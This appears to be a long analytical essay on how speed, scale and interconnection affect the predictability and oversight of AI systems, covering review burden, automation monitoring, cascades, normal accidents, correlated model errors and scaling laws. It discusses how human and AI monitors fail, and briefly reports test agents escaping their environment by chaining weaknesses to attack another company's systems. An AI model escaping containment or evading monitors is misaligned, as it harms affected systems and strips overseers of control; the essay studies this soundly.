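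Speeding up a process makes it less predictable to an overseer whose own pace stays the same, but it does not make the process more chaotic. If both ran ten times faster, the overseer could predict the process as well as before. For the same reason, chaos does not prevent useful forecasts when it is slow enough. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but forecasts of them hold for tens of millions of years, which is long enough for people to plan around eclipses.

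This formula is only a rough guide to AI. It strictly holds only for very small errors over very long times, and Boffetta and colleagues devote much of their review to real systems, in which the growth rate varies. An AI system also may not be chaotic in the respects that people care about. An agent that competently pursues a known goal will correct many small disturbances, just as someone driving to the airport makes up for a missed turn. The formula fits something like a market better, because nobody steers the market as a whole towards a goal.

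### Growth that raises its own speed

In these examples the process grows at a constant rate. In an intelligence explosion, the rate itself would rise. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems to do AI research. A simple model of self-improvement is

dA/dt = c·A<sup>r</sup>,

where c sets the initial pace and r is how strongly today's ability speeds up further progress. Two effects combine in r: better systems do more research, but each further improvement may also be harder to find. The table starts from A = 1 and c = 1 per year.

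| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | A becomes infinite after 12 months |

A grows at the rate c·A<sup>r−1</sup>, so by the a·d rule, the longest delay that still lets anyone steer the process is A<sup>1−r</sup>/c. With r = 2, this limit falls from a year to six and a half weeks after three doublings of A, while with r = 0.5 it rises from a year to nearly three. If r stays above 1, any safety procedure that takes a fixed time will eventually be too slow, however large the margin was at first.

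Ability cannot actually become infinite, and the equation leaves out every input to research except ability. Researchers also need computing power, which depends on chip factories and power stations that take years to build, and they have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people spend eight thinking and programming and two waiting for training runs. An AI system that thought and programmed infinitely fast would cut the project to two weeks, a fivefold gain. A better researcher might also shorten those two weeks by designing experiments that need less computing. Laboratories publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but those figures do not measure r. Quite possibly, r will be above 1 for a while and then fall as chips or experiments run short. That would rule out an infinite explosion, but even ten and a half months of growth at r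 = 2 would multiply ability by eight.

### The burden of review

Faster systems also produce more work for people to check. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents were involved. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports "as many as 10,000", which over 88 hours comes to as much as 880,000 agent-hours.

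A reviewer who spent one hour on every hundred agent-hours would need 8,800 hours, or more than four working years. To keep up with the run as it happened, OpenAI would have needed 100 reviewers working at all times, or about 300 people on eight-hour shifts. If they read one agent-hour in every hundred, chosen at random, they would see a fault that occurred once in 1,000 agent-hours about nine times, but they would have a 99% chance of missing a disastrous action that happened only once.

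Nobody needed to do this to check the mathematics, because OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematics is unusually easy to check in this way. A business plan or a new drug has no such checker, and even a valid proof is no evidence about what else the agents did with the computers they used. People have the most to review when they care about the agents' conduct as well as the answer.

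### The person who only watches

People are bad at monitoring even when there is little to read. Bainbridge noticed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, and then expect the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Psychologists had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

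When something goes wrong, the person monitoring the system is out of practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, whereas inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. Operators lose their sense of how hard to push, and when, if they don't use it. In the delay equation, an operator who is out of practice is likely to choose a bad k and lengthen d. Operators also need time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. The warning may also come late, because an automatic controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

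Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the computer has the job because it decides better or faster than the operator, so when the two disagree, it is unclear who is right. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Bainbridge drew these conclusions from other people's studies, mostly of control rooms. AI agents' work is more varied than instrument readings, so a person reviewing it might stay alert for longer. But someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row is in much the same position as the control-room operator. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time. By that standard, a person who must approve or reject each action within ten seconds does not have meaningful control.

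### Cut-outs, AI overseers and slowing down

One remedy is to automate responses that people are too slow to make. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers for the same purpose.

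A cut-out reduces the delay to almost nothing, but it needs something to measure and a limit set in advance. That works well for an agent's spending or the number of copies it makes. It is much harder to build a cut-out that trips when an agent misleads a customer, and impossible to set one for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Limits on individual agents can also miss a problem that the agents cause together. Chin and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request but not 1,000 at once. If 1,000 agents each send one request, no single agent has sent too many, so the total needs a limit too.

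AI overseers can judge a wider range of behaviour at machine speed. In the Navier–Stokes example, 100 AI overseers working at the agents' pace could do the 8,800 hours of review during the run, adding only 1% to the number of agents. Counted in steps, their prediction horizon would be as long as before the speed-up. This is the most direct answer to Wiener, because it makes the overseer faster.

However, people still have to deal with what the overseers find. If the overseers raised one false alarm in every 1,000 agent-hours, there would be 880 during the run, or ten an hour. If each took half an hour to handle, they would keep five people busy around the clock, which is manageable. But a fast agent can do a lot in half an hour, so the system would have to pause any suspected agent without waiting for a person.

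The more serious worry is that overseers will miss faults. An overseer built on the same model as the agents may have the same blind spots, and Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm has stopped working applies here too. People can partly answer it by planting known faults and counting how many the overseer catches, but this only measures its performance on faults they have thought of. An imperfect overseer can still be useful because it makes human review possible where it otherwise would not be, but its error rate then becomes one of the most important facts about the system.

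The remaining option is to slow the machine down. Bainbridge noted that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate people can follow, even when that is technically inefficient. With ten reviewers working 40 hours a week, the Navier–Stokes run would have taken 22 weeks instead of 88 hours. That delay would have been minor for a problem that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, but slowing down that much would be absurd for a system that defends a network against attacks lasting a few minutes. A firm that slows down alone may also lose business to one that doesn't.

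Developers can keep much of the speed by slowing only the actions that matter most. Liu and Xu would let AI handle routine, low-risk decisions alone, require supervision for moderate risks and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high. Agents could then draft and calculate at full speed but wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. This depends on recognising irreversible actions in advance, which is easy for a large payment but harder for one command among thousands that deletes the only copy of a file.

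## Why size and interconnection produce surprises

In the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* (2017), the computational social scientist Taha Yasseri argued that a system's complexity, and therefore its unpredictability, "increases exponentially as you add more and more individuals". He had studied Wikipedia's editing bots, some of which spent years undoing each other's work, and he expected larger populations of cleverer machines to be even more surprising. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar argument about agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. When such agents work together, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, and agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

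### Counting the possibilities

Yasseri doesn't say what he counted. He may have meant pairs of bots, since any two can come into conflict. A group of n bots contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 bots form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Doubling the number of bots roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which is far slower than exponential growth.

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of bots. If each bot is either working or idle, ten bots have 1,024 possible combinations and 100 have about 10<sup>30</sup>. Manheim gives the example of Texas Hold'em poker, where two players and the table can receive almost three trillion combinations of cards, and each further player multiplies that by roughly a thousand.

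A system with more possible states isn't necessarily harder to predict. If you toss ten coins, the share of heads will be between 45% and 55% only about a quarter of the time. If you toss 1,000, it will be in that range more than 99% of the time, even though the coins can land in about 10<sup>301</sup> ways, because almost all of those ways have nearly the same share of heads. Someone who wanted to know how every coin had landed would need one yes-or-no answer per coin, so their uncertainty would grow only in proportion to the number of coins.

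Unlike coins, bots respond to each other. Manheim argues that the betting in poker is harder to analyze than the cards, because each player must work out what the others' bets reveal and which are bluffs. Manheim also describes agents that are harmless alone but together push a system past a threshold, as when 1,000 agents each send an office one freedom-of-information request. Whether size makes a system less predictable therefore depends on how its members affect each other, which neither count measures.

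### When a large system stops correcting itself

The ecologist Robert May calculated in 1972 how such effects add up. He imagined S species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a disturbance if left alone. He then linked them at random. Each species affects any other with probability C, and the strength of the effect is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of σ. May found that a large system of this kind almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

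σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1. The 1 stands for the strength of each species' own tendency to recover. Each species feels the effects of about SC others. Because some push it up and others push it down, they partly cancel, and their combined push is typically about σ√(SC). When this exceeds the species' own recovery, the disturbance grows.

Suppose C is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. With 100 species, the left side is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, so the system is stable. With 200, it is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, so the system is unstable. The system becomes unstable at about 111 species, although no individual species behaves any differently.

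Past the threshold, disturbances also grow faster in larger systems, eventually at a rate of about σ√(SC) − 1. If a species on its own loses 63% of a disturbance in one day, a disturbance doubles every two days in a system of 200 species and about every 18 hours in one of 400. An overseer of the larger system therefore has less time to respond.

May's result supports Yasseri better than either count does, but it predicts a sharp threshold instead of exponential growth. It also assumes that the links are random. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found that stability depends heavily on the kind of link. In a predator–prey pair, more rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so the pair tends to correct itself. Pairs in which the species help each other, or harm each other, reinforce a disturbance. With C and σ as before, their criteria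 allow about 840 species if all the links are predator–prey, but only about 40 if the links are an equal mixture of mutual help and mutual harm.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. A checking agent that works harder when a writing agent makes more mistakes resembles a predator, and adding it may make the system more stable as well as larger. Trading programs that sell because others are selling reinforce each other. Yasseri would count both additions the same way.

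The arrangement of the links also affects stability. In May's example, systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable, but 35% were stable when the species were divided into three separate groups of four with the same number of links overall. A more realistic arrangement can also make a system less stable. In simulations by Allesina and Tang with C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, predator–prey systems were usually stable up to 314 species with random links, but only up to 149 when the links followed a standard model of real food webs.

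Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, point out that many biological systems, from cells to whole regions of vegetation and wildlife, are large, complex and stable. Size alone is therefore poor evidence of instability. These examples don't refute May's mathematics, which assumes interactions drawn at random, because evolution did not assemble biological systems that way. Applying the formula to AI agents would require measuring how strongly they respond to each other, and Yasseri offers no such measurements.

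An unstable system can still be predictable. Allesina and Tang note that the stability criteria describe only behavior close to an equilibrium. After leaving it, a system might settle at another equilibrium, oscillate regularly, or become chaotic, and only chaos makes long forecasts impossible.

### How far a failure spreads

A cascade is a chain in which one unit's failure triggers the next. How far it spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. R is like the gain of a feedback loop, except that the number of further failures varies randomly. Suppose that R is below 1, the system is very large, and each failure triggers others independently, with the number it causes following a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events). The average cascade then contains 1/(1 − R) failures, including the first,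 and the variance of its size is R/(1 − R)<sup>3</sup>.

| R | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 |

As R approaches 1, the spread grows faster than the average. When R is exactly 1, half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but about 8% reach 100 failures and 0.8% reach 10,000. They all start the same way, so an overseer who sees the first failure can't tell how large the cascade will become. If the overseer can estimate R only to the nearest tenth, they can't distinguish a system where cascades average 20 failures from one where cascades are limited only by the system's size.

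When R is well above 1, the size of a cascade is easier to forecast. If R is 2 in a large, randomly connected system, a cascade has about a 20% chance of dying out early, and otherwise it reaches about 80% of the system. This forecast is fairly precise, even though the likely outcome is terrible. Cascade size varies most, relative to its average, when R is near 1.

Adding connections can push R past 1. If 20 agents rely on each agent's output, and each has a 3% chance of failing when that output is wrong, R is 0.6. If 40 rely on it, R is 1.2. But adding connections can also lower R, because an agent that compares 40 sources may be much less likely to fail when one of them is wrong than an agent that relies on 20.

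*The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes controls for companies' AI agents, draws on this theory. It cites self-organised criticality, the idea that coupled systems drift towards states where small disturbances can set off "avalanches of all sizes". In a company, managers who see no large failure while R is 0.6 might keep adding connections until one occurs. The drift isn't inevitable, because they could also respond to small failures by removing connections. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also expects rare but large cascades in AI systems and their surroundings. Neither work estimates R for real agents, though researchers have begun to measure how errors spread among them.

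### Accidents that nobody could have expected

Estimating R requires knowing how failures spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which they spread in ways nobody had thought of. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) examines the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Pressure rose in one part of the cooling system while it fell in the reactor core. The operators feared overfilling the part where pressure was rising, so they cut back the emergency water supply, which left the core with less cooling.

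Perrow called this a "normal accident" because he thought such accidents were bound to happen in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Small failures then combine into something unfamiliar, and people don't have time to work out what it is. Extra safeguards may not help, because they also add parts that can interact. In his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

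Loose coupling between nuclear plants had a drawback too, because news of trouble that spread quickly within one plant hardly reached the others. Eighteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, the same kind of valve had failed at a plant near Toledo, Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer from the company that built both reactors wrote a memo saying that other plants needed a warning, but the company sent one only after the Pennsylvania accident. Companies that build products on the same AI model could miss warnings in a similar way if they don't tell one another about their incidents.

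*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains why Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because small mishaps escalate quickly, while complex systems need decisions from people on the spot who understand how they work. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled would have to centralise and decentralise its decisions at the same time.

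Researchers at Berkeley answered that some organisations do. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck. The formal chain of command is steep, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking anyone, and won't be punished for a false alarm. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so, so everyone is always either teaching or learning. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation, the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose.

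Both sides relied heavily on chosen examples. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the flight deck is only one part of a carrier and may not represent the whole. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) makes a more damaging criticism of Perrow. He had classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he ranked much lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make the theory circular.

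Leveson and colleagues also deny that reliable organisations prove Perrow wrong. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled. Engineers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Designers can therefore choose looser coupling if they accept some loss of efficiency. This seems the most useful conclusion from the dispute, and Perrow came close to it in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), where he recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. He also wrote that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, the kind his theory explains, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe.

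### Perrow's theory and AI

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's framework to AI. It argues that AI systems are already highly complex and will interact directly with each other as they spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly adds that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system has to show which interactions they mean.

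In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's label to the incident. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use the same incident to support a different theory, that organisations gradually come to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. They think this is happening at AI companies, where commercial pressure is intense and developers largely judge the safety of their own products. Their historical cases are three famous disasters, which they acknowledge show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

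Under Perrow's 2012 definition, an accident is normal only if everyone tried hard to be safe and the failures still combined unexpectedly. If a company had become careless, better management could have prevented the accident. The incident also differs from Three Mile Island in a way that Perrow's theory did not anticipate. According to Barkett and colleagues, the agents escaped by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. A stuck valve combines with another fault only by chance, but an agent trying to get past an obstacle may search for faults that work together, which could make otherwise extremely rare combinations common.

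Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that where the stakes are high, people and AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation. Aircraft carriers suggest how hard this would be, since their crews practise for months, keep to proven methods and adopt a new one only after some unit has shown that it is better. A company that replaces the model inside its agents every few months keeps changing the part of the organisation that it most needs to understand. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends retesting any agent after such an update, because the new version may disrupt how the whole group of agents works.

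### Why large groups are often easier to predict

Insurance companies rely on large groups being more predictable than small ones, which is the opposite of Yasseri's claim. They can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but with a million customers they can predict the total cost well enough to set a price. Individual surprises cancel out more completely as the group grows. If AI agents were like drivers, a large population would be more predictable than a single agent.

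Suppose each of n agents makes an error that varies around zero with variance σ² (σ no longer refers to May's links). If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the total. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 1,000 independent agents, the average has a thousandth of the variance of one agent. With ρ = 0.1, the average still has about a tenth, so the 1,000 agents cancel each other's errors only about as well as ten independent ones would. Increasing their number to a million would make almost no difference. The number of pairs does matter here, because it grows fast enough to stop even a weak correlation from averaging away.

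Correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong in the same way at once, can be hard to predict. An owner might run 1,000 agents that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of deleting a file they should have kept. If the agents fail independently, the owner will lose about one file a day and rarely more than five, and can keep backups and hire someone to restore the files. If a shared fault makes all the agents fail on the same day, the average is still one file a day, but the owner may see no losses for three years, take that as evidence of safety, and then lose 1,000 files at once.

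Averaging can also fail without any shared fault. When R is close to 1, a few enormous cascades account for most of the damage, so an average over many cascades settles very slowly. And if agents react to each other, one agent's error can spread to the rest. Insurers worry more about hurricanes than about car crashes for these reasons.

### Many products, few models

Thousands of AI products run on a small number of models, so a flaw in one model may appear in all the products built on it. Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judges would. A shared model also lets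 its developer fix a flaw in every product at once.

Buying models from different companies may give less protection against shared errors than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

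Some of this agreement arises simply because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, but some of that correlation could also arise without a shared fault. If three excellent forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have made the same large error. Still, averaging the three models' forecasts helps little. With a correlation of 0.78, it reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

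Tests of computer programs avoid this problem, because a correct program should pass every time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Shared mistakes could also weaken oversight by AI. Kim and colleagues found that models marking other models' answers tended to overrate those weaker than themselves, because they accepted mistakes that they would have made too.

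In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging formula to trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging more models could not reduce it below about 0.010, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5. The correlation was higher among more capable models.

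They then simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share grew. The researchers next gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which stated that the asset's published value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on the lower value. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Because the commentary told the traders what to do, the experiment partly measures how readily models follow bad instructions. It still shows that adding more of the same agents can make a market more or less predictable, depending on whether the information they share is true.

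A more capable model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them may happen everywhere at once. Using a variety of models would help if their faults differed, but variety can also cause surprises. Yasseri worried about self-driving cars trained in Germany meeting cars trained in Italy at a junction, each making its own prediction of what the other will do. Identical cars would predict each other better, but they might all fail to detect the same cyclist.

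## Experiments on single models: does behaviour become less predictable with scale?

A group of AI agents can surprise people because of how its members interact, but also because each member is erratic. Experiments on single models can test whether developers can foresee what a larger model will be able to do, and whether a finished model behaves consistently. People often confuse these two questions, but a model may consistently show an ability its developer didn't foresee, and a developer who forecasts a model's average score exactly may still not know which questions it will get wrong on a given run.

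### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They track its progress by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the typical value of p has risen from about 13.5% to 15%. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers speak of scaling laws. In the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022,

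loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Developers estimate the other constants from small models, so they can estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. If α were 0.3, for instance, using ten times as many parameters would halve the second term.

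People use models for particular abilities, though, and these can change with scale quite differently from loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day. One task is likewise a tiny part of everything that the loss averages over.

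*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such jumps emergent. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. It listed 137 examples.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is q<sup>4</sup>. A small model with q = 30% scores 0.8%, a medium one with q = 53% scores 8%, and a large one with q = 95% scores 81%. Those scores look like the GPT-3 jump, even though single-digit accuracy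 rose without a sudden jump. The small model would also have a 44% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so it could easily seem to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps in ability became steady improvements. When they went back to marking each answer simply right or wrong but set many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing marking schemes. By choosing a harsh enough scheme, they also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

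A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump is real for anyone who relies on the answer. But a developer who had tracked single digits could have foreseen it, which makes it much less worrying for control. Researchers still dispute how many jumps can be foreseen this way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, cites work by Steinhardt and colleagues that found jumps even under gradual marking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to a jump in models' ability to add large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. No curve of ability against size would have predicted that jump, because it came from a change in how people used the models.

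Some jumps may also be due to chance. Training starts from random parameter values and runs through the examples in random order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of the same size on addition, varying only these random choices. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly could not. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average improves steadily, but someone who trains a single model of each size may see failure followed by sudden success. Developers rarely train their largest model more than once, so even if they knew the odds of success, they might not be able to predict the result.

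### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered a different number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity probably reflects poor measurement. One reading test seemed to show no trend only because the models in that study were too similar, and a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

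Better methods have since reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small neural network on the past scores of many published models and uses it to extrapolate. On 66 tasks its forecasts missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts the final scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from about a twentieth of the way through its training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, a forecast based on the loss missed the final score by 9 points, while one based on a measure tailored to the task missed by 0.3. Both curves had fitted the early data very well, so a good fit to small models is poor evidence that a forecast will hold for large ones.

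Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores developers could achieve with a given amount of computing power. For each of six tests, they drew a curve that 98% of one period's models fell below, then checked whether the next period's models fell below it too. On four tests, between 96% and 100% did. On difficult mathematics, too many scored above the curve for the forecast to hold, presumably because developers had found better ways to train models to reason. However, the study compared old and new models only within the same range of computing power, so it tested the forecasts over time but not on much larger models.

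Larger models seem easier to predict in one respect. Developers must choose training settings, such as how strongly each example adjusts the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of settings on models of different sizes. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, and with 134 million, 28.1% did, so an imperfect choice was less likely to spoil the larger model. Small models' sensitivity to these settings also helps explain why forecasts from them have so often failed. When the researchers tried only 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound over long extrapolations, and their largest model had 268 million parameters, about 650 times fewer than GPT-3.

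Developers can therefore forecast many test scores to within a few points, and none of these studies establishes that the forecasts get worse as models grow. Developers are less able to forecast abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, so the company had in effect released the whole of GPT-3 without meaning to. Ganguli and colleagues expect this problem to grow with size, because a larger model can do more things and its developers can check only some of them. That seems to be the best reason to think that scale makes new models more surprising, though it is based on how much there is to test and not on a measurement of surprise.

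### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

A finished model can also surprise people by answering the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what this means for how capable systems will fail. A system that pursued the wrong aim competently would tend to go wrong in the same way every time. One that was merely a "hot mess" would go wrong differently each time. To tell the two apart, they used a standard formula from statistics:

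error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples that came with the question,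 so the scatter includes sensitivity to irrelevant context as well as chance. For SWE-bench they recorded which of the software's automated tests each attempted fix passed.

Their clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in almost every comparison when they sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. In an extreme case, which they picked because it varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected on nearly every attempt.

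The effect of size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose with size, though the data were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

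They also trained tiny models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models ended up closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

### When a ratio rises and the spread falls

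Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it is a ratio. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two models each answer it many times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 90 | 99 |
| Typical scatter (standard deviation) | 5 | 3 |
| Bias² | 100 | 1 |
| Variance | 25 | 9 |
| Total error | 125 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high because its bias has fallen even further than its variance. If unpredictability means the spread of outcomes, the larger model is more predictable. Hägele and colleagues say in their summary of the study that both bias and variance naturally fall as models grow. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that larger models behave more erratically overall.

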